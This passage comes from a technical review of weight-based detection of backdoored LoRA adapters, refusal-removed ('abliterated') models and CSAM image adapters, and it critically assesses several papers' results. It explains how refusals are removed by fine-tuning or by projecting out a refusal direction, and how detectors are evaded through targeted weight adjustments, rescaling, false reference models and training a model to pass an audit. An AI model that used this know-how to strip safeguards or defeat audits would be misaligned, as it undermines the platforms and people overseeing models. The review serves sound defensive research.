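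The detector computes 20 numbers from an adapter's updates to W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O in a single layer, the 21st. Logistic regression then turns a weighted sum of these numbers into a probability that the adapter is poisoned. There is a separate detector for each of three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Each detector was built using 400 harmless adapters, trained on eight datasets, and 100 poisoned ones. The trigger was either the rare token "cf" or the phrase "Important update:", and the poisoned examples made up 1%, 3% or 5% of the training data. The final test used another 50 harmless and 50 poisoned adapters, and all three detectors classified every one correctly.

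The test adapters had the same two triggers as the training adapters, so the perfect score does not show how the detectors would handle a new kind of backdoor. The task may also have been easier because the backdoor was meant to produce one short word, "HACK". In Llama, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues translated the strongest output direction of the W_O update into tokens and looked for words related to "HACK". With 5% poisoning, the first such word was on average about fifth in the list, but with 1% poisoning it was usually not in the top 20. A backdoor that subtly changes the code a model writes may not leave a word like this in the weights.

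The detector also examines only one layer's attention matrices, whereas the backdoor that Lelle located by patching activations depended mainly on the MLPs. The choice of layer matters too. On a combined measure of how well the two classes separate, from 0 to 1, layer 21 scored 0.79 and layer 9 only 0.07.

### A classifier that reads the whole update

Another approach is to train a neural network to find the useful patterns. *PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) multiplies B and A for each adapted query and value matrix and stacks the products. This avoids the arbitrary split between B and A, but for Llama-2-7B it produces an input of 64 matrices of 4096 by 4096, or more than a billion numbers. A convolutional layer shrinks this input, and further layers classify it.

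Sun and colleagues built a collection of 13,300 harmless and backdoored adapters. In each setting, they trained a detector on 80% of the adapters and tested it on the other 20%. Accuracy was between 98% and 100% across five datasets, several kinds of trigger and seven base models. In the one setting where they tried training on only 100 adapters, accuracy was 97%.

The classifier was also tested on adapters unlike those it was trained on. Half of the test adapters were backdoored, so an accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing.

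| Training adapters | Test adapters | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 256 | Rank 8 | 98.7% | 1.000 |
| Rank 256 | Rank 2048 | 96.0% | 0.995 |
| LoRA | DoRA | 99.3% | 1.000 |
| LoRA | AdaLoRA | 50.0% | 0.000 |
| Trigger is a sentence | Trigger is a rare word | 54.3% | 0.851 |
| Trigger is a rare word | Trigger is a sentence | 50.0% | 0.670 |
| Trigger is a sentence structure | Trigger is a writing style | 95.3% | 0.986 |
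| Trigger is a writing style | Trigger is a sentence structure | 50.0% | 0.849 |

The classifier worked well on adapters with new ranks but usually not on those with new triggers. In the latter cases, the AUROC was often much higher than the accuracy, because the classifier still tended to give backdoored adapters higher scores than clean ones, but its threshold was wrong. A platform could not easily correct this, since it would need labelled examples of the new attack to find the right threshold.

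The AUROC of 0.000 means that every backdoored AdaLoRA adapter scored lower than every harmless one. A classifier trained on AdaLoRA adapters was 100% accurate, so the weights did contain a clear signal. But the pattern that indicated a backdoor in LoRA adapters indicated a harmless adapter in AdaLoRA. Sun and colleagues suggest that AdaLoRA's changing ranks may be responsible.

Training on more varied attacks helped. Sun and colleagues trained classifiers on three kinds of trigger at once, using a loss that groups adapters of the same class together. Averaging the weights of three such classifiers gave between 90% and 95% accuracy on the fourth kind of trigger. A base model with matrices of a different shape still requires a new classifier.

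### Size or concentration?

Lelle tried 19 simple statistics on adapters for Qwen2.5-1.5B, and the best one measures how unevenly the update is distributed across the model. It is the standard deviation, over all 196 adapted matrices, of the typical size of an entry in each matrix. This size is the Frobenius norm divided by the square root of the number of entries, which is 15.3/√6 ≈ 6.2 in the example with strengths 15 and 3.

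Lelle's averages for the seven matrix types show why the spread is more sensitive than the mean. The sizes are in units of 0.0001.

| Matrix | Clean adapters | Poisoned adapters |
|---|---|---|
| W_Q | 1.643 | 1.657 |
| W_K | 1.639 | 1.657 |
| W_V | 1.707 | 1.714 |
| W_O | 1.801 | 1.826 |
| MLP, gating | 2.850 | 2.933 |
| MLP, upward | 2.221 | 2.279 |
| MLP, downward | 1.645 | 1.676 |
| Mean of the seven | 1.929 | 1.963 |
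| Standard deviation of the seven | 0.422 | 0.446 |

Poisoning raises the mean by 1.7% and the standard deviation by 5.7%. The values spread further apart because the gating matrix's update, which was already the largest, grew the most.

Across all 196 matrices, the spread was between 1.024 and 1.052 in the four clean adapters and between 1.062 and 1.119 in the 30 poisoned ones. These ranges don't overlap, so the AUROC was 1.000. Most measures of concentration did much worse, with some between 0.52 and 0.64, but the entropy of the MLP updates scored 0.917. Lelle therefore goes too far in concluding that the theory of a dominant channel is "decisively rejected".

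Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found nearly the reverse. When they used one statistic from one matrix at a time, the Frobenius norm had an average AUROC of only 0.57 to 0.61, depending on the model, compared with 0.75 to 0.83 for concentration. Kurtosis reached 0.98 in Llama.

The choice of harmless adapters could explain much of this disagreement. All of Lelle's adapters learned the same task from the same 546 messages, so their updates were nearly the same size and a small increase stood out. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used harmless adapters from eight datasets, whose updates can differ in size for reasons unrelated to malice. Adapters on a public platform vary even more, so a size threshold is unlikely to work there.

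### When the seed matters more than the poison

Lelle's statistic failed on a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, even though the task and training data stayed the same. Its AUROC fell to 0.65 on a set of 4 clean and 19 poisoned adapters. None of the other statistics exceeded 0.70, and the best detected 9 of the 19 poisoned adapters at a threshold that flagged no clean ones.

The statistic varied mainly because of the random seed, which sets the starting values in A, the order of the training data and the choice of poisoned examples. The table gives the range of the statistic for each seed, across both clean and poisoned adapters, in units of 0.00001.

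| Seed | Range of the statistic |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.73–6.00 |
| 2 | 6.14–6.38 |
| 42 | 6.23–6.42 |

A heavily poisoned adapter with seed 1 had a lower value than a clean adapter with seed 2. Poisoning raised the statistic by about four times the standard deviation among clean adapters in the 1.5B model, but by about a quarter of that standard deviation in the 7B model. Lelle suggests comparing a suspect adapter with clean adapters trained from several seeds. This would show how much variation to expect, but not what a clean adapter with the suspect adapter's seed would have looked like.

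The most useful statistic also changed with the model. In Llama-3.2-1B, the spread scored only 0.56, while the average size of the update scored 1.000. But that test had only three clean and three poisoned adapters. A statistic unrelated to poisoning would rank all three poisoned adapters above the clean ones one time in 20 by chance, and trying many statistics makes such a result more likely.

Thresholds depend on the rank as well. These are the values for Qwen2.5-1.5B, again in units of 0.00001:

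| Rank | Clean adapters | Poisoned adapters |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7.75–8.13 | 8.29–8.55 |
| 16 | 10.24–10.52 | 10.62–11.19 |
| 32 | 12.55–12.81 | 13.04–13.43 |

The statistic separates poisoned from clean adapters at each rank, even at rank 8, where the backdoor worked only about half the time. But a threshold of 10.52, the highest clean value at rank 16, would miss every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flag every clean one at rank 32.

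A platform can read the rank from the adapter's configuration file and choose the threshold accordingly, but it usually cannot read the learning rate or the number of training steps, which also affect the size of an update. The statistic uses BA without the scaling factor α/r. Including the factor would not make the thresholds agree. Because α was 16 at every rank, the clean values would be around 16 at rank 8, 10 at rank 16 and 6 at rank 32.

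### Training objective or training recipe?

A detector can score well by recognising how someone trained an adapter, without recognising anything harmful. This is a problem for Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*. Paul made 38 rank-8 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, including:

- ten healthy adapters, trained to imitate good answers
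- eight trained to prefer harmful answers to harmless ones
- six trained to prefer unhelpful answers to helpful ones
- ten built directly from differences in activations, without training, to weaken refusal or encourage flattery.

The adapters with reversed preferences used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour one over the other.

Paul described each query and value update by its size, shape and direction. One measure of shape was the stable rank, which is the squared Frobenius norm divided by σ₁². In the example with strengths 15 and 3, it is 234/225 = 1.04. Paul measured direction by the cosines between the update's top output directions and those of an average healthy adapter. A logistic regression trained on 23 adapters separated healthy from altered adapters among the other 11 with an AUROC of 1.00.

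However, all the healthy adapters were trained by imitation and none with DPO, so the classifier could have learned to distinguish the training methods. Healthy adapters trained with DPO on ordinary preferences would have tested this.

The comparison between the two kinds of reversed preference avoids that problem, because both used DPO with the same settings. The AUROC was again 1.00, but on five test adapters. The main direction of variation among the DPO updates, which Paul computed without using the labels, also separated the two kinds perfectly. This is stronger evidence that the training data affect the weights in a recognisable way. But the DPO adapters shared a random seed, and each used only 200 training examples. Within a group they differed mainly in the number of training steps, from 50 to 2,000, so a test adapter may have been little more than an earlier or later stage of a training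 adapter. Other data with the same objective might also affect the weights differently.

Paul then measured how often the models complied with 330 harmful requests. The average compliance rate was 11.2% for healthy adapters, 15.3% for those trained to be unhelpful and 26.6% for those trained to prefer harmful answers. Across 24 adapters, the rank correlation between the classifier's score and harmful compliance was 0.72.

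This correlation mostly reflects the difference between healthy adapters, which scored near 0.001, and DPO adapters, which scored near 0.999 whether or not they had become much more harmful. Among the adapters trained to prefer harmful answers, the size of the update had a rank correlation of about 0.99 with compliance. But size and compliance both increased with the number of training steps, so this result may not hold for adapters trained with different settings.

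The classifier also failed on the adapters built from activation differences. Each scored lower than every DPO adapter, which Paul reports as an AUROC of 0.00. That figure compares them only with other altered adapters, but detection depends on how they score against healthy ones. These adapters also made the model produce gibberish, so they are a poor test of how the classifier would handle a working attack.

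### Attackers who know the detector

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume that the attacker does not try to evade detection. They acknowledge that an attacker could spread the backdoor over more channels or matrices, though this might make the backdoor less reliable.

Lelle's statistic would be even easier to evade if a platform applied it as defined. Halving B and doubling α leaves the model's behaviour unchanged but halves the statistic. Including α/r in the calculation would prevent this. An attacker could still lower the learning rate or train for fewer steps to make the update smaller.

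Sun and colleagues tested attackers who train their own copy of the detector on the same data. Such an attacker can adjust the adapter's weights in small steps that lower the copy's suspicion, and hope that the original detector is fooled too. Random noise never worked, but repeated, targeted adjustments did:

| Strength of the adjustment | Evaded detection | Backdoor success | Accuracy on clean inputs |
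|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 99.9% | 97.1% |
| Weak | 16% | 98.3% | 97.1% |
| Medium | 65% | 79.1% | 97.1% |
| Strong | 100% | 45.5% | 96.9% |

In this test, the adapters remained just as good at their ordinary task, and only the backdoor became less reliable. Sun and colleagues, however, conclude that evasion has a drawback for the attacker because it damages the model. After the strong adjustment, the backdoor's success rate had a standard deviation of 48 percentage points, as would be expected if the backdoor survived almost intact in nearly half the adapters and vanished in the others. In that case, an attacker could test several adapters and publish one that still worked.

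### The base-rate problem

With the 5% false alarm rate in the earlier example, almost all the flagged adapters were harmless. Even a 1% rate may be too high. If a platform hosts 100,000 adapters, of which 50 are malicious, a detector that catches all 50 but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones will flag about 1,000 harmless adapters.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 50 | 0 |
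| Harmless | about 1,000 | about 98,950 |

Fewer than 5% of the flagged adapters are malicious. For half of them to be malicious, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.05%, or one in 2,000. The platform could not delete everything the detector flags, but the detector could still be useful as a first filter, since it leaves about 1,050 adapters to examine instead of 100,000.

None of the tests on language models was large enough to establish a false alarm rate as low as 0.05%. A detector that makes no mistakes on n harmless adapters could still have a false alarm rate as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested 50 harmless adapters per model, so even a perfect result would be consistent with a rate of nearly 6%, or almost 6,000 false alarms on this platform. Showing that the rate is below 0.05% would require testing about 6,000 harmless adapters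 without a single false alarm, and they would have to resemble the ones people upload.

Lelle's main test included only four clean adapters. If the threshold is the highest of four clean values, a fifth clean adapter from the same training process has a one in five chance of exceeding it. The AUROC of 1.000 does not reflect this chance, because it describes only the adapters in the test.

### Screening image adapters

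Weights-only detection is especially useful for image models, because running an adapter to see whether it produces child sexual abuse material (CSAM) could mean creating illegal images. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, therefore develops a test that never generates an image.

Adapter descriptions are not a reliable alternative to inspecting the weights. Africa and colleagues examined 63,288 image adapters on a large platform and found detailed training records for only 21%. Uploaders can also leave out or falsify this information.

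The test uses u₁, the strongest output direction of each update to the matrices that bring the text prompt into the image network. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image model, the directions from 16 matrices form a list of 12,480 numbers. The idea is that an adapter trained on one subject has to add something subject-specific to the network's activations, and u₁ should capture it. The direction also does not depend on the update's strength.

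The researchers trained no harmful adapters. As a proxy, they used 300 adapters trained on synthetic, harmless pictures of adults, youths or children. A classifier using u₁ distinguished the three groups with an average AUROC of 0.993. In a larger set of 957 adapters with seven kinds of subject, the AUROC was 0.979 with u₁ and 0.850 with the Frobenius norms.

Africa and colleagues also guarded against the problem that weakens Paul's results by choosing the rank, learning rate and optimiser at random for each adapter. A classifier could not recover any of these settings from u₁, so the high scores probably reflect the subject of the images. Detection may be harder in language models. Han and colleagues' method predicted the attributes of faces much better than the emotions expressed in training texts.

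To measure false alarms, Africa and colleagues applied the age classifier to 627 adapters trained on unrelated subjects, such as birds and textures. It assigned none of them to an age group with a probability above 0.7. By the same 3/n calculation, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.5%, or roughly 500 false alarms among 100,000 adapters. The test provides much stronger evidence about false alarms than any of the language-model studies. It does not show how many of the adapters a platform is looking for would score above 0.7.

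Detection still worked, but less well, when the subject appeared only in response to a trigger. In 60 adapters that showed a given age only when the prompt contained a rare phrase, the average AUROC was 0.83, compared with 1.00 for matched adapters without a trigger. For the child group alone, it was 0.96. The paper compares 0.83 with a chance level of 0.33, but that is the chance level for three-class accuracy. Chance for AUROC is 0.5, so the result is closer to chance than the paper suggests.

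The researchers could not test whether a detector trained on harmless pictures of children would recognise adapters for abuse material, and this is the largest uncertainty. Each base model needs its own detector, and the method does not cover adapters that change only the part of the model that processes text. The researchers also found two moderately effective ways to evade the detector and withheld the details.

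### Searching for an undisclosed concept

The age classifier works only because its designers knew to look for age. When Africa and colleagues tried to find unusual adapters without labels, their method recognised textures and scenes but did no better than chance on age.

Qiu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models*, start without a list of suspected subjects. They use the input directions of the update, which determine what it responds to. For an input z, the size of the response satisfies

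‖ΔWz‖² = σ₁²(v₁·z)² + σ₂²(v₂·z)² + …

A prompt that lies along the strongest input directions should therefore activate the adapter strongly. To score each token, the method takes its cosine with each of the top two input directions, squares both cosines, and multiplies the results. A token with cosines of 0.6 and 0.5 scores 0.36 × 0.25 = 0.09, while one with cosines of 0.9 and 0 scores 0.

An evolutionary search combines words and phrases into prompts, then keeps and varies the high-scoring ones over 100 generations, without generating any images. The method then generates images for a short list of prompts, with and without the adapter. It looks for a prompt whose images are consistent with one another, similar to those from the other short-listed prompts, and different from the base model's.

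Qiu and colleagues measured success by the average cosine distance between the resulting images and reference images of the true subject, so lower is better. Their method scored 0.114, compared with 0.383 for the best alternative that also had no information about the subject, and 0.183 for a method that received example images of the subject. Some of the prompts contained the original trigger. For example, the search found both names for an adapter trained on an invented person called Elise Rowan.

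The last step generates images, so the method does not rely on weights alone, and a platform could not use it to look for illegal material. Finding triggers this way would also be harder in a language model. In the image models, the text encoder's output goes directly into many of the adapted matrices, so scoring a prompt takes little compute. In a language model, the input to a matrix in layer 21 depends on the 20 layers before it, so scoring a prompt would require running most of the model.

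## Can a model whose refusals were removed be recognised?

A model whose refusals were removed can usually be recognised, but the reliable tests need a trustworthy copy of the original model. Such models mostly reach users as merged checkpoints, so an inspector has to subtract the original weights to see what changed. The change is easier to see with some removal methods than with others.

### Fine-tuning on compliant answers

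One way to remove refusals is to train the model on harmful requests paired with answers that comply. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, did this with one GPU and less than $200. They tested the model on 783 harmful requests, most of them written by GPT-4. The original model refused 95% of these and the fine-tuned model refused 0.6%. A person also read all the fine-tuned model's answers, so the 0.6% figure does not depend on a search for stock refusal phrases. Scores on two general benchmarks stayed about the same, going from 0.62 to 0.63 on one and from 0.82 to 0.83 on the other.

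The directions of the adapter's channels depend on the training, so an inspector has no fixed pattern to look for in the weights and has to rely on trained classifiers like Paul's.

### Removing the refusal direction

The other way to remove refusals is to edit the weights without training. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they subtracted the average activations on 128 harmless instructions from those on 128 harmful ones. This gave a candidate direction for each layer and token position, and they kept the one that worked best on separate prompts.

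Removing this direction from the residual stream made the models answer most harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, one model refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

Let r̂ be the refusal direction, scaled to length one. To stop a matrix W from writing along r̂, the edit replaces it with

W′ = W − r̂r̂ᵀW.

The weight difference is therefore

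ΔW = −r̂(r̂ᵀW).

Because r̂ is a single column and r̂ᵀW is a single row, ΔW has rank one, the lowest rank a nonzero change can have. In the SVD of ΔW, the output direction is r̂ (up to sign), the input direction is r̂ᵀW scaled to length one, and the singular value is the length of r̂ᵀW.

For example, let W have the rows (5, 0) and (0, 5), and let r̂ be (0.6, 0.8). Then r̂ᵀW is (3, 4), so the edit has a strength of 5.

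| Matrix | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| W | (5, 0) | (0, 5) |
| ΔW | (−1.8, −2.4) | (−2.4, −3.2) |
| W′ | (3.2, −2.4) | (−2.4, 1.8) |

Both columns of W′ are multiples of (4, −3), which is perpendicular to r̂. Whatever the input, the edited matrix writes nothing along r̂.

Arditi and colleagues apply this edit to every matrix that writes to the residual stream: the embedding matrix and, in each layer, W_O and the MLP's down-projection matrix. In a model with 32 layers, this changes 65 matrices along the same output direction. Nothing in ordinary fine-tuning would cause such a match, and it is very unlikely to occur by chance in a space with thousands of dimensions, so this is one of the easiest weight changes to recognise.

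### An audit with two signals

People often call this method "abliteration", a blend of "ablation" and "obliteration". *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (Hurtado, 2026) combines a measurement of a model's activations with one of its weights, both of which compare the suspect checkpoint with a reference model.

The activation signal shows how far apart the model keeps harmful and benign prompts along the refusal direction. For each layer ℓ, the audit finds the refusal direction r̂_ℓ in the reference model. It then computes

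gap(M) = the average over the middle layers of (μ_harmful − μ_benign)·r̂_ℓ,

where each μ is model M's average activation in that layer at the last token of the prompt. The signal is the ratio

ρ = gap(suspect) / gap(reference).

If the two averages are 8 units apart in the reference model and 2 units apart in the suspect, ρ is 0.25. A value near 1 suggests that refusal is intact, and a value near 0 suggests that it is gone. Hurtado found the directions using 500 pairs of harmful and benign prompts. The prompts in each pair had the same topic and leading verb, so that the difference would reflect refusal and not the subject.

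The weight signal is the share of each weight difference's squared size that lies in its strongest channel:

E₁ = the average over matrices of σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …).

The average covers W_O and the MLP's downward matrix in the middle third of the layers. It is 0.96 for the earlier example with strengths 15 and 3, 0.06 for sixteen equal channels, and 1 for a pure removal of the refusal direction. Hurtado took this measure from WeightWatch, a method that can also monitor a model while it runs.

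To combine the signals, the audit puts both on a common scale and adds them:

s = z(−ρ) + z(E₁),

where z subtracts the average over a set of checkpoints and divides by the standard deviation. A model that is one standard deviation below average on ρ and one above on E₁ scores 2.

Hurtado tested the audit on 57 public checkpoints whose refusals had been removed and 37 benign ones. They came from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and from versions of Qwen that DeepSeek had trained to reason. A separate model judged whether each checkpoint still refused, based on its answers to harmful prompts. To see how well the audit works on new models, Hurtado left one family out when setting the threshold and then tested on that family. Balanced accuracy averages the share of refusal-removed models that the audit flags and the share of benign models that it clears.

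| Signal | AUROC, all families | Flagged correctly, unseen family | Flagged wrongly, unseen family | Balanced accuracy, unseen family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ | 0.84 | 83% | 27% | 0.78 |
| E₁ | 0.90 | 72% | 11% | 0.81 |
| Both | 0.95 | 90% | 11% | 0.89 |

The combination worked best, but its advantage over E₁ alone was small (0.04 in AUROC, with a 95% interval from 0.005 to 0.09). With a threshold set on all the families together, the audit missed 4 of the 57 models. The abstract gives this figure alongside the results for unseen families, but the 90% detection rate for unseen families means about six misses.

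The test results are probably better than they would be in practice. DeepSeek's versions of Qwen are close relatives of the other Qwen models, so an "unseen" family may not be very new. Hurtado also left out 14 checkpoints that carried a label such as "abliterated" but still refused. Most of the remaining models came from makers who advertised the lack of refusals and had no reason to hide it. The false alarm rate of 11% is far too high for automatic rejection, so Hurtado recommends reviewing flagged models manually.

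### What each signal misses

The activation gap measures only one direction, at the last token of the prompt. It can miss an edit that removes refusal along several directions, because r̂ captures only part of such a change. It can also miss changes in reasoning models, where refusal may be determined during the written reasoning that follows the prompt. With a threshold of 0.5, ρ identified only 63% of the refusal-removed models.

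These edits still concentrate the weight difference in a few directions, so E₁, with a threshold of 0.5, detected 90% of the edited models. But E₁ responds to any concentrated change, including harmless ones, and it wrongly flagged 22% of the benign models, compared with 14% for ρ. The combined score also wrongly flagged 14%, or five models. Two of the five were among the nine benign checkpoints that blend several models' weights.

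Hurtado also treats the correlation of −0.41 between ρ and E₁ as a sign that the two signals complement each other. That correlation alone is weak evidence. Removing refusals lowers ρ and raises E₁, so the two would be negatively correlated even if exactly the same models could be identified from either one. The higher AUROC of the combination is better evidence.

In another experiment, Hurtado projected out a direction perpendicular to r̂. The edited model still refused, and none of its answers were unsafe. The gap hardly changed (ρ was about 0.99), while E₁ was 1.0. Hurtado presents this as a case in which E₁ makes up for the weakness of ρ, but by the audit's own standard, E₁ gave a false positive and ρ gave the correct result.

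### Removing refusals or strengthening them?

E₁ cannot show whether an edit removed refusals or strengthened them, because it is calculated only from squared singular values. The projection changes the weights by −r̂r̂ᵀW, and restoring exactly what it took out would change them by +r̂r̂ᵀW. Both changes have the same singular values, so E₁ is 1 for each.

Hurtado confirmed this with a model whose refusals had been removed. Training it with a published hardening method raised its refusal rate from 12% to 100%, but E₁ was still 1.0. None of the 37 benign models in the main test had been hardened this way, so the false alarm rate could be higher on a platform that hosts hardened models. The audit depends on ρ to distinguish hardening from refusal removal.

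The weight difference does contain the missing sign, and Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleave*, use it in a more specific test. Let u be the strongest output direction of ΔW. The row uᵀW describes what the original matrix wrote along u for each input, and uᵀΔW describes what the edit added. The test computes

a = −cos(uᵀΔW, uᵀW),

and sets negative values to zero. Removing the refusal direction makes the two rows exact opposites, so a is 1. If the edit amplifies what W already wrote along u, a is 0. For ordinary fine-tuning the two rows are usually almost perpendicular, so a is close to 0. The test also checks whether W_O and the MLP's downward matrix changed along the same output direction.

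Huang and colleagues tried this on 44 public checkpoints from six model families. All 23 models whose refusals had been removed scored at least 0.09 on the combined measure, and all 21 benign models scored at most 0.03. A test using only the share in the strongest channel, which is essentially E₁, missed 6 of the 23 when its threshold was high enough to avoid false alarms. The share was about 0.99 for most of the edited models, but some tools rescale the rows of the matrix after the projection, which spreads the change over many directions, much as DoRA's magnitudes do. In two models edited this way, the share was only 0.014.

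The perfect separation is encouraging, but 21 benign models are too few to establish a low false alarm rate. By the 3/n rule, the true rate could be as high as 14%. Huang and colleagues did not include any hardened models, so the sign remains untested on them.

The same test flagged four models whose refusals had been removed on only one subject. These models still refused 74% to 99% of harmful requests about other subjects, so a tester who asked a few standard questions could easily have missed the change.

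### Edits along several directions

Some newer models resist the removal of a single direction, and current tools often edit several. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, compared older and newer models from the same developers and found that the newer ones were harder to edit in some families but not in others. The edits that changed specific directions had ranks from 1 to 6, and one optimised method used rank 50. The way developers train refusals may affect how well a model resists these edits. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports that training on refusals with varied openings can raise stable rank and weaken attacks that remove one direction.

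Extra directions make the mark less distinctive. If an edit has k directions of equal strength, E₁ is 1/k, which is 0.5 for two directions, 0.17 for six and 0.02 for fifty. In Huang and colleagues' collection, two benign models with merged LoRA adapters had E₁ values of 0.34 and 0.43, so a threshold low enough to catch an even edit along six directions would flag both. Real edits are usually uneven, which makes them easier to detect. Hurtado's audit caught the models made with a tool that removes several directions, and the four models it missed were all ordinary abliterations.

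The more specific test can also give a weak signal. Of Huang and colleagues' 23 refusal-removed models, 22 scored about 0.88 or more. The other had a different edit, of higher rank in each matrix, and scored 0.09. Its share in the strongest channel was 0.65, so the simpler measure gave a much clearer signal in this case.

An inspector could add up the shares of the first six or fifty channels instead of using only the first. This would catch more edits but would also flag almost every merged LoRA adapter, since an adapter's whole update fits into r channels. The inspector would then need other evidence, such as ρ, to tell which of the flagged models had lost their refusals.

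### Does rounding hide the change?

Merging rounds the edited weights to the checkpoint's number format, which is often bf16, a 16-bit format with between two and three significant digits. This rounding changes nearly every entry slightly, so the difference between the merged and original weights almost always has full rank in the strict sense.

The noise is very weak, however. Suppose a 4096 by 4096 matrix has entries of about 0.02. Neighbouring bf16 numbers of that size are 0.00012 apart, so rounding typically shifts an entry by 0.00012/√12, or about 0.000035. If the errors are independent, the formula for random matrices gives a top singular value of

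2 × 0.000035 × √4096 ≈ 0.005.

The projection is far stronger than the noise. If r̂ has no special relation to W, each entry of r̂ᵀW is also about 0.02, so the row's length is about 0.02 × √4096 = 1.28, more than 250 times the top singular value of the noise. The total squared size is about 0.02 for the noise and 1.28² ≈ 1.64 for the edit, so E₁ should be about 0.99, as Huang and colleagues found in most of the edited models.

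An inspector can recover the approximate rank of a merged adapter in the same way, by counting the singular values clearly above 0.005. This works less well when the update is very weak, because any change to a weight smaller than half the gap between neighbouring numbers in the storage format rounds back to the original value and is lost in the merge. One of the two benign LoRA merges changed the weights by only 0.4% of their total size. In the example matrix, rounding noise would account for nearly a fifth of the squared size of such a change.

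### The wrong reference model

Detection may still work if someone mistakenly compares a model with the wrong reference. Hurtado compared a refusal-removed version of a Qwen3 chat model with the pretrained base model instead of the original chat model, so the weight difference also included all the changes from chat training. E₁ fell from 1.0 to 0.77, which was still high enough for detection.

This result depends on how much the intermediate training changed the weights, so it would not hold for every model. Huang and colleagues' collection includes a version of Llama-3.1-8B that DeepSeek trained to reason. That training changed the weights by 44% of their total size, and someone later removed the model's refusals with an edit of only 1.9%. If an inspector compared the edited model with the original Llama, the edit would make up about 1.9²/(1.9² + 44²), or 0.2%, of the squared difference,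 and E₁ would give little sign of it.

An uploader who chooses the reference model can defeat the audit. Submitting the edited model as its own reference makes ΔW zero and ρ 1 by definition. Naming another refusal-removed model from the same family also defeated the audit in both cases Hurtado tried, with ρ at 0.69 and 0.73. The platform therefore has to choose the reference itself and obtain it from the original developer.

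A checksum can give limited help in recognising a model whose refusals were removed. It is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file almost certainly changes the code. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, points out that a matching checksum proves only that the file is the expected one. If the uploader supplies both the file and the checksum, a match does not show whether the model is safe. Hurtado recommends a checksum signed by the developer, or hardware that certifies how the model was trained.

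Even a genuine reference does not protect the audit against every attacker. With full access to a small Qwen model's weights, Hurtado trained the model to pass the audit, and it still gave unsafe answers to all 20 harmful test prompts.

### Recovering a missing reference

Sometimes the original model is no longer available, or nobody knows which version the uploader used. If several people have fine-tuned it with LoRA and published the merged results, an inspector may be able to reconstruct it. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, showed how. Let two merged models be W + M₁ and W + M₂, where M₁ and M₂ are their LoRA updates. Subtracting one from the other removes W and leaves

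(W + M₁) − (W + M₂) = M₁ − M₂,

whose rank is at most r₁ + r₂. The task is to find a single matrix W that differs from every one of the merged models by a low-rank update.

The method first averages the merged matrices to estimate W. It subtracts this estimate from each merged matrix and keeps the r strongest channels of the result as an estimate of that model's update. It then subtracts each estimated update from its merged matrix and averages the results, which gives a better estimate of W. The method repeats these steps until the estimate stops improving.

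Horwitz and colleagues recovered Stable Diffusion 1.5 from five public adapters. On a measure of visual difference where 0 means identical, the recovered model's images scored 0.009 against the original's, compared with 0.48 for images from a simple average of the merged models. For the language model Mistral-7B, they used 12 models fine-tuned on conversations or 8 fine-tuned on preferences, and the recovered models gave answers very similar to the originals'.

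The same subtraction can expose a false claim about a model's origin. Horwitz and colleagues added a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 to a set of models based on version 1.5. The version 1.5 models differed from one another by low-rank matrices, but the added model differed from each of them by a full-rank matrix, which made it easy to identify.

But Horwitz and colleagues did not show that their method can recover the original weights after full fine-tuning, where the updates don't have a low rank. Their errors for Mistral were far smaller than bf16 rounding would allow, so they probably used merged weights stored at a higher precision. Checkpoints in bf16 would give a less exact result. More fundamentally, the method recovers whatever the merged models have in common. If all of them started from a model that had already lost its refusals, the recovered "original" would lack refusals too,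 and comparing a model with it would not reveal the removal.

### Testing without a reference

Some scanners try to work without a reference. Google's *Introducing AMS* (2026) presents a tool that measures how well a model's activations separate harmful from benign content. In chat models with intact safety training, the two are typically 4 to 8 standard deviations apart, and the separation collapses when someone removes that training. According to *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026), the tool classified 10 of 14 model configurations correctly.

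The tool did worse on Hurtado's larger collection. Using fixed thresholds and no reference, it caught 35% of the refusal-removed models from unseen families and wrongly flagged 6% of the benign ones. Its other mode, which uses a trusted reference, caught 42% but wrongly flagged 20%. Hurtado's ρ caught 83%, so having a reference is not enough by itself, and what the test compares with it also matters.

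Tanveer's backdoor scanner can also run without a reference. Of five models with backdoors, it labelled four "backdoored" and one "suspicious". It also labelled all 17 clean models "suspicious", so it could not clear any model for use.

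## What does running the model add?

A classifier can label an adapter malicious from its weights, and E₁ can show that an edit was concentrated, but neither shows what the model now does. An inspector who runs the model can look for inputs that use the changed directions, compare its activations with the original's, or train the model to describe the change. These methods have worked well on models built for research, but most of those models were narrowly trained and many used LoRA, so the results may not carry over to the models people publish.

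### Watching the changed directions

In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) describe WeightWatch, a monitor that needs the reference model but no examples of the attack. It works in three steps:

1. In each layer, subtract the reference weights from W_O and the MLP's downward matrix, and take the 20 strongest output directions of each difference.
2. Run the model on ordinary chats. For each direction, record the lowest and highest cosine with the residual stream at any token.
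3. Flag a new input if any token's cosine falls outside the recorded range by more than 0.01, then widen the range to include it.

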